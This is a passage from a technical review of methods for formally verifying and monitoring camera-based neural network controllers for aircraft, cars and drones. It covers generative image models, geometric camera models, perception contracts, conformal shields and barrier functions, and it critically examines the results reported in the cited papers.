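*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera of a taxiing aeroplane with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. This generator receives the aeroplane's position and heading, so it can produce an image for any chosen state. Two further inputs, called latents, account for differences between images taken in the same state.

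The network that reads the images is small. As Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels are reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. The GAN was still too complicated for the verification tool, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate it and joined that to the network that reads the images. The combined network has four inputs (position, heading and two latents), hidden layers of up to 256 neurons, and two outputs, the estimated position and heading. Katz and colleagues then divided the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells and applied standard verification tools.

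Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as strong as the variety of images the generator can produce, which they measure with a recall metric. Recall is roughly the share of real images that the generator can reproduce, while precision is the share of its images that look real. Recall matters more for verification because the proof does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce. Unrealistic images only make the proof harder, since the system has to be safe for them too. High recall on a sample is encouraging, but it can't rule out real images that the generator misses.

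Bounding one step at a time also loses information. Suppose, in suitable units, that an aeroplane's offset p and heading θ change as follows:

p' = p + θ

θ' = −p

If p starts between −1 and 1 and θ starts at zero, p is exactly zero after two steps. A verifier that stores a separate range for each variable puts both between −1 and 1 after the first step. It doesn't record that each is the negative of the other, so after the second step it puts p between −2 and 2. Cai and colleagues avoid some of this loss by composing the image model, the network, the controller and the dynamics into a single function and unrolling it, that is, chaining several copies. The verifier then bounds a later state directly in terms of the initial one, but it has to analyze a much deeper network.

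They also introduced a harder test, in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. One network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another chooses the braking force from that estimate and the true speed, 20 times per second. At this rate, their method was inconclusive for 38 per cent of the starting states with greyscale images from a GAN, and they reported no result for colour images.

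### A world model with sunlight as an input

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses the braking test but replaces the GAN with a world model, a network trained to generate what a sensor would observe. Geng and colleagues had already verified a closed loop with a world model in 2025, but their model produced only one image per state, with no variation in lighting or weather.

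The latents of a GAN have no direct physical meaning, so a range such as the taxiing study's −0.8 to 0.8 does not correspond to any known set of conditions. In the new model for colour images, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent rescales and shifts its features and colours. Standard verifiers can bound all of the model's operations. The model has 28,591 parameters and was trained in about 30 seconds on frames from the driving simulator CARLA.

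The starting states range over distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second. Akinwande and colleagues divide them into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and treat every cell as follows:

1. Simulate 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents. If any leads to a collision, mark the whole cell as falsified.
2. Otherwise, bound the possible images, the distance estimate, the braking force and the next state, step by step. The cell is verified if the car has certainly stopped before it could have reached the obstacle.
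3. If the bounds are too loose, tighten the approximations and split the cell into up to 36 smaller ones (144 for three of the grey cells).
4. If that fails, unroll several steps and bound them together.
5. As a last resort, work backwards from the collision to find all states that might lead to it, and try to show that the car cannot be in any of them at some intermediate step.

A cell that fails all of these remains unresolved.

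| Image model | Method | Verified cells | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The large number of falsified cells is weak evidence about perception. With the constants in the paper, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from top speed. In about 32 per cent of the starting states, no controller could stop the car in time. The cells whose results depend on perception are mostly among the remaining states.

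Working backwards was the most productive step, verifying 3,774 grey cells and 4,216 colour ones. Unrolling added three grey cells and no colour ones, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it helps so little. They have yet to analyse 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved colour cells, and they estimate that the whole colour benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The colour result also required a different perception network. The original uses attention, an operation whose outputs verifiers can bound only loosely, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters. In a separate comparison, they spent ten GPU-hours verifying each of three networks. They verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network of the original size (1.73 million parameters). The last was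 the most accurate, with a mean distance error of 0.17 metres instead of 0.38. Choosing a network that is easier to verify can therefore mean accepting larger errors.

A verified colour cell is safe at every sun altitude, even if the sun jumps between frames, because the verifier lets the latent vary freely at each step. The proof covers only images like those of the one simulated town in the training data, and excludes rain, fog and other obstacles. The paper also does not claim that its bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes them.

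### How close the generated images are

Akinwande and colleagues compared the image models with simulator frames set aside for testing. They measured root-mean-square pixel error, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Test | Image model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
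| Taxiing | Network imitating the GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models do better throughout, although the comparison for colour images favours them somewhat. The world model received the true sun altitude of each frame, while the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range. The GAN's training data are unpublished, so it may also have learned from rather different scenes. The taxiing test favoured the imitating network, because it had learned from a GAN whose training set included the test frames.

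Even the best braking model has a typical pixel error of 0.118, or about 30 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The only benchmark with a complete proof, meaning no unresolved cells, uses the grey GAN, whose images have a structural similarity of only 0.449 and do not look much like the simulator's, let alone a real camera's.

Neither measure directly shows how image errors affect the network's distance estimate, which is what matters for the proof. A few wrong pixels at the lower edge of the obstacle could change the estimate by metres, while a large error in the sky might not change it at all. Comparing the network's estimates on generated and recorded images of the same state would be more informative. Akinwande and colleagues plot these estimates, but they show only the median and a band for the middle half of the frames, and a proof about every image depends on the extremes.

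### Images from geometry

Estornell and colleagues object that methods with learned image models may not give true outer bounds, because nobody knows whether the generator leaves something out. Geometry offers a model without training. In a pinhole camera, a point that is a metres to the side and d metres ahead appears u pixels from the image centre, where

u = F · a / d

and F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 600, the edge of a sign 1.5 metres to the side appears 45 pixels from the centre when the sign is 20 metres ahead.

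Since pixels are discrete, nearby positions can produce identical images. Here u rounds to 45 for every distance between 19.78 and 20.22 metres. If the whole image stays the same over a region, running the network once gives its estimate for every position there. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, discussed below, mentions earlier work that divides a scene into such image-invariant regions. This is difficult because there are many regions. Each additional edge in the scene changes pixels at its own set of distances, and higher resolution makes every region smaller.

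Interval images, also mentioned there, cover larger regions by recording the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges are valid but don't record how pixels vary together. Suppose a thin post appears at pixel 45 from some positions and at pixel 46 from others. The interval image allows each of these pixels any value from "no post" to "post", so it also includes an image with two posts and one with none. A verifier would have to show that the car is safe even if the post disappears.

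Estornell and colleagues keep part of the connection by bounding each pixel with linear functions of the object's movement. They divide the scene into objects that can rotate and shift independently, such as the two arms of a double pendulum. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. From the box of states, compute the range of rotations and shifts for each object.
2. With a tool called DeepG, find linear upper and lower bounds for every pixel of the moving object and of its mask, which marks the pixels that the object covers.
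3. Blend the objects with the background, and use CROWN to bound the image and then the controller's command.
4. Apply the dynamics to obtain a box containing the next state, and repeat.

For a single object, the blending rule is

pixel = α · object + (1 − α) · background

where α is the mask's value at that pixel.

They tested the method on three standard control problems, with fully connected networks of six layers and colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding the image for one step took between 4 and 26 seconds at the highest resolution. For the double pendulum, increasing the resolution from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100 pixels gave 100 times as many pixels but took only 11 times as long. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps but grew looser with time and, on the whole, with resolution.

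These proofs cover images in which flat drawings rotate and shift in front of a known background, as they do in the simulators used for the tests. Estornell and colleagues check how tight their sets are by sampling simulated states, and say that real scenes would need a further guarantee linking simulation to reality. An older method for landing aircraft, NNLander-VeriF (2022), also derives exact constraints on images from a range of camera positions, but Estornell and colleagues point out that it allows only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a translation. The survey by Mitra and colleagues lists the environment as deterministic for the geometric methods it covers and as stochastic for the GAN methods.

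### An estimator with a certified error

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses a pinhole model both to train a network and to bound its error. The network takes a black-and-white image of a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings, and estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation).

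They write the camera itself as a network with fixed parameters. It first projects the corners of each polygon in the object onto the image. For every pixel, it then computes one number per edge, whose sign shows on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside the polygon if all these numbers C₁, …, Cₙ have the same sign, which is the case exactly when

|C₁| + … + |Cₙ| = |C₁ + … + Cₙ|

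For example, with −2, −3 and −1, the sum of the absolute values and the absolute value of the sum are both 6. With −2, −3 and 1, they are 6 and 4, because the signs are mixed. Since |C| = max(C, 0) + max(−C, 0), the usual building blocks of a neural network can perform this test. For runway markings with 76 corners, one layer of the model has 47 million nodes, and drawing a 640 by 480 pixel image takes 31 milliseconds.

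To certify the estimator, Santa Cruz and colleagues test it on a grid of poses and record its largest error, ε. Any other pose is at most η from a grid pose. Suppose the image changes by at most L₁ per unit of movement, and the estimate by at most L₂ per unit of change in the image. Moving from the grid pose then changes the true pose by at most η and the estimate by at most L₁L₂η, so the error is at most

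ε + η · (L₁L₂ + 1)

(The published bound adds to η a term for different poses that give the same image. They found none on the grid and set the term to zero.)

For a road sign between 0.35 and 1.5 metres away, a grid of 1.58 million poses gave ε = 375 millimetres. With η = 50 millimetres, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.165, the certified bound is 434 millimetres. For a small model of runway markings, 1.2 to 4 metres away, the bound is 2.03 metres and 31 degrees. This guarantee is weak, because an estimator that ignored the image and always reported the centre of the permitted region would be wrong by at most 1.64 metres and 20 degrees, measured as ordinary distances. The trained network's errors are usually much smaller than its bound, with a median position error of 128 millimetres.

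The proof also has a gap at L₁, which Santa Cruz and colleagues set to 1 without deriving the value. A black-and-white image has no such constant, because a pixel flips from black to white at a precise position, so an arbitrarily small movement can change the image by a whole pixel. One could repair the argument by bounding how many pixels can change between a pose and its nearest grid pose.

The treatment of real images is more convincing, because the theorem explicitly allows for them. If at most n² pixels differ from the ideal image, the bound grows by L₂n. For the sign, 10,000 wrong pixels would add only 16.5 millimetres, wherever in the image they are. But a large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting could exceed any reasonable allowance. Santa Cruz and colleagues also compared the model's images of the sign with images from an event camera, which records changes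 in brightness, and report a close resemblance. This is evidence from a real camera, although its images had first been averaged, converted to black and white, and cleared of small specks.

### Keypoints verified together

Many systems estimate a pose in two stages. A network first finds keypoints, such as the nose and wingtips of an aeroplane, and a geometric algorithm then computes the pose from them. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies the first stage for all keypoints jointly. Suppose the pose is acceptable whenever two keypoint errors satisfy |e₁ + e₂| ≤ 2. Separate checks with equal limits can guarantee this only if they require |e₁| ≤ 1 and |e₂| ≤ 1. They would therefore reject errors of 2 and −2, even though these sum to 0.

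Their network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters. It reads images of 64 by 64 pixels. For each of 23 keypoints, it produces a heatmap whose brightest pixel marks the keypoint's estimated location. The verifier starts with an image of a parked aeroplane and up to four altered versions, for instance with a vehicle added, and covers every weighted average of these images. It encloses the heatmaps for all these averages in a zonotope, a symmetric polytope that is easy to compute with. An optimization solver then searches the zonotope for heatmaps whose brightest pixels would violate the joint limit. If there are none, the network is robust for all the averages.

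With one object added beside the aeroplane and pose errors of up to 10 degrees and 4 to 20 metres allowed, the joint method verified 199 of 200 cases, and the older keypoint-by-keypoint method verified 95. When these limits were halved, the joint method verified 196 of 198 cases and the older method verified none. At a tenth of the original limits, the joint method verified only 10 of 97 cases, although 86 of the 97 passed a test with 100 random averages. A case took about 12 seconds on average with one added object and the widest limits, and up to 253 seconds with four objects overlapping the aeroplane.

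Averaging an image that has a vehicle on the left with one that has it on the right gives two half-transparent vehicles, never one vehicle in between. Weighted averages describe changes in brightness well, but Luo and Liu varied brightness by at most 2 levels out of 255. They also derived the keypoint limits from the pose limits by a linear approximation, so the proof about keypoints does not strictly carry over to the pose. The method starts from individual images instead of states, so it cannot follow a vehicle through the closed loop. It could still help prove conformance around images with known poses.

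### Image models as contracts

Any image model implies a perception contract, with

M(x) = {N(I(x, z)) : z in Z}

The contract M(x) is the set of all estimates that the network can produce from the model's images of state x. If the joined system is safe, this contract is correct in the broader sense of Li and colleagues, in which every run with permitted estimates meets the requirement. Conformance means that the network's estimates on real images stay within M(x), even if those images look different from the model's. One can test this on labelled images, as with the set-valued abstractions learned from data.

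Those abstractions scale much better for a system that already has labelled images, because computing one requires running the network but not analysing its layers. LaneNet and the braking system both have only two state variables. Hsieh and colleagues took 18 minutes to build a contract for LaneNet, whose images are 512 by 256 pixels. The complete analysis of the braking system took over 1,000 GPU-hours for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

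Both approaches rest on an assumption about untested images. A contract learned from data requires conformance on all of them. Verification with an image model requires that the model can produce every relevant image, or at least one that leads to the same estimate. This second assumption isn't obviously safer, and pixel errors test it less directly than conformance does.

Image models have other advantages. They work for networks that turn images directly into commands, like those of Estornell and colleagues, which produce no estimate for a contract to restrict. After retraining the network, an engineer can repeat the analysis with the same image model. A failure found this way comes with a starting state and, in the colour braking test, a sun altitude for each frame, so engineers can try to recreate it on a test track. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in world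 models also occurred in real systems. The model has to produce only one realistic image sequence to reveal such a failure, but a proof of safety requires it to include every realistic sequence.

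## Monitoring and acting on uncertain estimates at run time

Perception contracts, error rates and camera models all map a true state to the estimates it can produce. At run time, a vehicle has only the estimate, so it needs the reverse map, from that estimate to the states that could have produced it.

### From an estimate back to the possible states

A contract M assigns a set of permitted estimates M(x) to every true state x. The preimage of an estimate x̂ is the set of states in which the contract permits it:

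M⁻¹(x̂) = {x : x̂ is in M(x)}

If the perception module conforms to the contract, the preimage M⁻¹(x̂) always contains the true state x. Conformance means that the estimate x̂ is in M(x), so x is in M⁻¹(x̂) by definition.

This argument does not use correctness, the condition that every permitted estimate is safe, so a contract that suits an offline proof may be useless at run time. The vehicle in the earlier example removes half of its estimated offset in each step and must stay within 1 metre of the centre line. At a true offset d, its largest correct contract permits estimates from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2. The preimage of an estimate of 0 is then every offset from −1 to 1, which is the range already assumed. If the module is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, a contract with that limit narrows the preimage to offsets from −0.3 to 0.3. The best contract at run time is therefore the smallest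 one that still contains the module's errors.

### Learning the set of possible states

One can also skip the contract and train a network to predict the set from the estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra do this in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* for a small drone that has to land on a pad. The drone knows its own position from a motion-capture system but has to find the pad by camera. The inverse perception contract is a small neural network that takes the drone's state and the estimated pad position, and returns a centre c and a matrix C. These define an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position p:

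{p : ‖C · (p − c)‖ ≤ 1}

The training loss penalizes an ellipsoid when the true position lies outside it or just inside its surface, and it also penalizes the ellipsoid's volume. Without the volume penalty, the network could avoid every error by returning an ellipsoid as large as the room.

A theorem in the paper bounds the probability that the ellipsoid misses the true position. One term of the bound grows with the square root of the number of network parameters divided by the number of training samples. There were 5,000 samples, and a single layer of the network has more than 8,000 weights, so the bound is unlikely to be informative here. A test on a new flight is better evidence. The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19 per cent of measurements. (The paper puts the number of measurements at about 300, but a single miss in 300 would already be 0.33 per cent.)

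The drone must switch off its motors inside a box above the pad that is 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high. It proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the pad's position and compute the ellipsoid.
2. If the ellipsoid fits into a box of the required size, fly to the middle of its top and switch off the motors.
3. Otherwise, fly to the nearer surface of the ellipsoid, on the line towards its centre, and measure again.

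If the ellipsoid in step 2 contains the true position, the drone is guaranteed to switch off inside the box. It landed correctly in all ten test runs. A version that treated every measurement as correct failed in nine out of ten.

Sun and colleagues tested this with a conventional program that recognizes a printed marker, not a neural network. Most of its error came from a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system. The 0.19 per cent miss rate is also an average over all measurements, whereas the drone lands only when the ellipsoid is small. If misses are more common among small ellipsoids, the risk of a miss at landing is higher than this average.

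### Acting on the riskiest state

Unlike the drone, a car in traffic usually can't wait for a better measurement and has to act on the one it has. Miao and colleagues correct the estimates that a simulated car uses to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The YOLO object detector finds the other vehicle, and LaneNet finds the lane.

They learn the preimage with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables instead of fixed numbers. Each query draws new weights, so repeated queries with the same estimate return a spread of possible states. The training data were 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving. At run time, the correction has four steps:

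1. Sample possible states from the current estimate.
2. Discard those outside the invariant R, the set of safe states in which the vehicle should remain.
3. Pick the remaining state with the highest risk J.
4. Give the controller the exact measurements that belong to this state.

The risk function J must order the states so that if J(x₁) ≥ J(x₂), any command that keeps the vehicle in R from x₁ also keeps it in R from x₂. By conformance, the true state is among the candidates, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller is safe with exact measurements, so its command is safe for the chosen state and, by the ordering of J, for the true state.

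For the distance to the vehicle ahead, such an ordering is plausible, since braking hard enough for a car 10 metres ahead is also hard enough for one 15 metres ahead. For steering, it cannot hold in general. A sharp right turn can save a vehicle about to cross the left edge of its lane but send one about to cross the right edge off the road, and a sharp left turn does the opposite. So whichever of these two states J ranks higher, some command is safe in that state and unsafe in the other. Miao and colleagues tuned the weights in J by trial to meet the condition, but no choice of weights removes this conflict. The conflict matters most when the candidates include both sides of the lane, which is when perception is least certain.

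The test covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With exact measurements, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks' estimates, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction recovered 33 of the other 45, but the results differed greatly between controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Recovered by the correction |
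|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to non-conformance, because their logs contain true states outside the learned preimage. Non-conformance is probably only part of the explanation. In a separate test, 8.8 per cent of true states were outside the preimage, so many of the recovered runs must have contained non-conforming frames too. The roads and weather were the same for all three controllers, so some controllers either handle such frames better or keep the car in states where such frames are rarer.

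The corrected car took 2.8 per cent longer on average to complete the recovered scenarios than a car with exact measurements, so the correction did not bring the car nearly to a halt. The uncorrected car's times can't be compared because it crashed or left its lane in these scenarios. In one recorded run, the corrected car briefly steered sharply as the road's curvature increased, because the preimage had become large.

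### Commands that are safe for every possible state

Choosing a command that is safe for every state in the uncertainty set does away with the risk ordering. Control barrier functions are a common way to do this. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state that is at least zero exactly when the state is safe. The controller may use only commands for which

dB/dt ≥ −γ · B

with a positive constant γ. B can then fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

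Suppose a car controls its speed u directly and must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle at distance s. With B = s − 5 and γ = 0.5 per second, the condition is u ≤ 0.5 · (s − 5). At 20 metres, the car may drive at up to 7.5 metres per second. If the 20 metres is an estimate that may be wrong by 3 metres, the obstacle could be as close as 17 metres, and the limit falls to 6 metres per second.

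Dean, Taylor and colleagues introduced measurement-robust control barrier functions for learned perception in 2021. These add a margin, based on the error bound, to the barrier condition, so that a command that satisfies it at the estimated state is safe for every state within the bound. The margin makes the car in the example stop at an estimated distance of 8 metres, although the obstacle may be 11 metres away. In other systems, a large error bound can leave no command that satisfies the condition. For example, if the bound is so large that a vehicle could be about to leave the lane on either side, no steering angle is safe in both cases.

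The error bound can come from conformal prediction. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, mentions such a method by Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) and describes its bounds as uniform over time. A barrier function needs uniform bounds because the argument that B never becomes negative fails if the error exceeds the bound at any moment.

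A barrier function limits one command at a time. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, plan a whole manoeuvre in advance, together with the rules for correcting it along the way. Their method has three parts:

- A pretrained vision network turns each image into features. A learned projection reduces these to a few numbers that approximate a linear function of the state.
- A polynomial b(x), fitted to calibration data, bounds the error of this approximation in each state x.
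- An optimizer chooses a planned trajectory and feedback rules that compute each command from all measurements so far. It also computes a tube around the trajectory that contains every state the vehicle could reach with errors up to b(x), and it requires the whole tube to satisfy the constraints.

The last part uses system level synthesis, which gives the method its name. It optimizes how the states and commands respond to each disturbance, rather than the feedback rules. This makes the problem convex for a linear system. For nonlinear systems, Leeman and colleagues use repeated linear approximation and bound the error it causes.

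Because b depends on the state, the optimizer can route the vehicle through places where the images are informative. In one test, a simulated car crossed a car park under an overhead camera, with a dark patch hiding part of the view. The optimizer planned a route around the patch, while a planner that assumed exact measurements sent the car through it. Over 750 runs, the car violated a constraint in 1.6 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for the planner that assumed exact measurements. A third planner, which favoured routes with informative images but kept no safety margin, violated constraints in 55.9 per cent.

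A valid error bound and valid dynamics would have prevented all violations, so a violation rate of 1.6 per cent means that some assumption failed. The error bound b is the most likely to have failed, because the fitting procedure lets some calibration errors exceed the polynomial. When Leeman and colleagues fitted b to 50 calibration points, it covered 91.4 per cent of the errors at 500 random states. When they used 500 or more points, it covered 99 per cent.

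The method had no violations in a test with a simulated drone, but neither did the planner that assumed exact measurements. For a small racing car with a laser scanner, Leeman and colleagues report that their method was safe in all runs, compared with the 93 per cent that Yang and colleagues reported. A real wheeled robot in an office also stayed inside the computed tubes in three runs. This is a useful demonstration on hardware, but three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

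### A shield that acts on sets

For systems with a finite number of states and actions, a shield can play the part of the barrier function. A shield is a component that blocks actions likely to lead to a violation. Scarbro and colleagues first construct one for perfect perception. Let σ(x, a) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps, if the system takes action a in state x and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits a in x if

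σ(x, a) ≤ λ

for a chosen limit λ. They then use conformal prediction to make the perception network return a set of states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The conformal shield permits an action only if the original shield permits it in every state of the set.

In the coarse taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, for example, an aeroplane that is left of the centre line and pointing left has to turn right, while one that is right of the line and pointing right has to turn left. If the prediction set contains both states, the shield permits no action.

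Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for the whole run only under perfect perception. If the system starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within m steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ

With λ = 0.1, the strictest limit in the experiments, this bound rises from 41 per cent after five steps to 96 per cent after 30. To keep it below 1 per cent over 30 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0003. Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state, so they always permitted at least one action, even when every action was dangerous. The fixed limit λ makes a bound for the whole run possible, but the system can get stuck when no action meets it.

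For imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that any permitted action satisfies σ(x, a) ≤ λ in the true state x with probability at least 1 − α. This would follow if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded system encounters. The distributions differ because the shield changes which actions the system takes and therefore which states it visits. They suggest collecting new calibration data several times with the shield in place, but leave this to future work. Even this guarantee would cover only a single step and would assume perfect perception afterwards.

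The shield was tested on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aeroplane. The network sorted camera images into five positions and three headings, and a model checker computed the probabilities of different outcomes for runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the coverage of the prediction sets from 95 to 99 or 99.5 per cent made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but more likely to get stuck.

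The probability of completing the run is more informative here than the failure rate, because a robot that gets stuck early has fewer chances to fail later. At 95 per cent coverage, this probability was higher than with an ordinary shield that relies on a single estimate, but at the higher coverages it was lower because the robot was very likely to get stuck. Like the earlier taxiing models, this one treats successive images as independent given the state, so its probabilities may be wrong when bad light persists.

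### Monitors that certify formulas from images

A monitor evaluates a specification while the system runs, without changing its commands. Hoxha and colleagues designed their image-based monitors so that operators can change the specification formula without retraining the network.

Hoxha and colleagues' semantic monitor uses seven numerical predicates, such as the clearance in front of a robot. For each predicate and each of five time windows, it predicts the lowest value in the window, which is the robustness of "always", and the highest, which is the robustness of "at some point". These 70 numbers are enough to evaluate any combination of these statements with "and" and "or", by taking minima for "and" and maxima for "or". Hoxha and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how the result is computed, a less informative representation would not be enough for all such combinations.

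One calibration can cover all the formulas at once. For each calibration run, Hoxha and colleagues scale the errors for each of the 70 numbers and take the largest overestimate. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a margin, which the monitor subtracts from every prediction. Since minima and maxima never rise when their inputs fall, lower bounds on the 70 numbers give a lower bound on every formula without a union bound. The verdict is "safe" if this lower bound is above zero and "uncertain" otherwise. The monitor never reports a violation, because it has no upper bound on the robustness.

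They also tested a simpler monitor that predicts only the seven current values and stores earlier ones. It is easier to train, and in the simulated crossroads it needed a margin of 0.21 for the shortest window, compared with 0.33 for the semantic monitor. For the longest window it needed 2.25, about four times the semantic monitor's margin.

For traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Hoxha and colleagues drew bird's-eye images from the recorded positions of vehicles instead of using camera images. The table gives results for the semantic monitor on three safety requirements, each of which had to hold throughout a short window. The margins come from calibrating each formula separately, which makes them tighter than those from the shared calibration.

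| Requirement | Truly held (% of time steps) | Certified safe, 90% guarantee at a random time | Unsafe steps wrongly certified | Certified safe, 90% guarantee for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| Second | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Third | 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| All three | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For the first requirement, the monitor certified almost a third of the unsafe time steps as safe. The 90 per cent guarantee allows this because its coverage is marginal. Only about 4 per cent of the steps were unsafe, so the guarantee could hold even if the monitor misjudged all of them. With the stronger guarantee for the whole run, the monitor certified no unsafe steps as safe in the test, but it certified far fewer safe ones.

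### Monitors based on reference images

In Kapoor and colleagues' Embedding Temporal Logic, a predicate holds if the current image's embedding is close enough to those of reference images. They set the distance threshold either by maximizing the F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, on labelled runs, or by conformal prediction. The conformal method takes the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the concept is present, and computes a conformal bound from these values. With the chosen probability, the monitor then detects the concept in a new run whenever it is present.

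Kapoor and colleagues call this second threshold safety-oriented, but high recall suits "never enter the danger zone" better than "eventually reach the goal", where a false detection is worse than a missed one. In their navigation test, the conformal threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, so a larger share of the reported arrivals was false.

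The test used 100 runs of a simulated car. With the F1 threshold, the monitor agreed with the true verdict more than 96 per cent of the time, and its F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85. It identified the order of two goals correctly in every run. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, its mean F1 score was 0.817, slightly above the best competing method's 0.790, but its score was only 0.593 on a block-sorting task.

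On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.813 and found the right order of events in four out of five episodes. A general vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, scored 0.390. The one failure occurred where different stages of the task had similar embeddings. Five episodes are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

At every step, the monitor gives a positive or negative verdict on the run so far. For "always avoid", a negative verdict means that a violation has occurred. For "eventually reach", it means only that the robot has not arrived yet, so an operator should not treat it as an alarm. The monitor has no separate verdict for an image that resembles neither the reference images nor anything in the calibration data. If the image's embedding is far from the references, the monitor reports that the concept is absent.

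### When the uncertainty set is large

The methods respond very differently to an estimate that could have come from many states:

| Method | Response to high uncertainty | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse contract for landing | Move and measure again | The drone never lands |
| Perception correction | Act on the riskiest sampled state | Slower driving, sharper steering |
| Robust barrier function | Permit fewer commands | An early stop, or no permitted command |
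| VISION-SLS | Plan a detour | No feasible plan |
| Conformal shield | Permit fewer actions | The system gets stuck |
| Semantic monitor | Report "uncertain" | Someone else has to decide |
| Embedding Temporal Logic | None | A definite verdict that may be wrong |

VISION-SLS has an advantage here because it can show, before the vehicle sets off, that no safe plan exists. With the barrier function and the shield, there may be no safe command left while the vehicle is moving and must still act. One remedy is to define the invariant R so that a single fallback command, such as full braking, is safe from every state in R. The controller then always has at least one safe option, whichever candidate state in R is the true one. Full braking suits a car with enough distance to stop. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so its fallback would be to climb away, which must still be possible from every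 state in R.

None of these methods guarantees that the system finishes its task. The landing drone could keep measuring forever, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a new measurement need not be more accurate than the last. Moving before measuring again probably helps, because a second image from the same place is likely to contain the same error. A car that braked at every "uncertain" verdict would also often brake unnecessarily. For the first Waymo requirement, when the guarantee covers the whole run, it would brake at 48 per cent of time steps, although the requirement held at 96 per cent of them.

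A small uncertainty set that misses the true state is more dangerous than a large one, because it triggers no response. Sun and colleagues observed this when they increased the drone's camera buffer from one frame to five, which delayed the images further, without retraining the network. The network had no information about the longer delay and did not enlarge its ellipsoids enough to allow for it, so the share that missed the pad's true position rose from 0.19 to 11.05 per cent.

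## When deployment differs from the data behind the guarantee

A longer camera buffer was enough to void the landing drone's error bound, although nobody had touched the network or the controller. Any bound learned from data describes one combination of surroundings, perception module and states visited. Changing any of these can make the bound wrong, but the repairs differ:

| Change | Proof of correctness | Evidence about perception errors |
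|---|---|---|
| New environment (weather, place, simulator to reality) | Still valid if the dynamics are the same | Needs new labelled images |
| Retrained perception module | Still valid | Rerun the module on labelled images kept out of training |
| New controller or learned policy | Must be redone | Error rates for single states still hold, averages over states do not |

Retraining is the easiest change to deal with if engineers have held back some labelled images. Training on every image where the old module failed, as engineers may be tempted to do, leaves none of those images for testing the new one. A retrained module also produces different estimates and therefore different commands, so the vehicle will visit states it did not visit before.

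### When a policy finds the detector's errors

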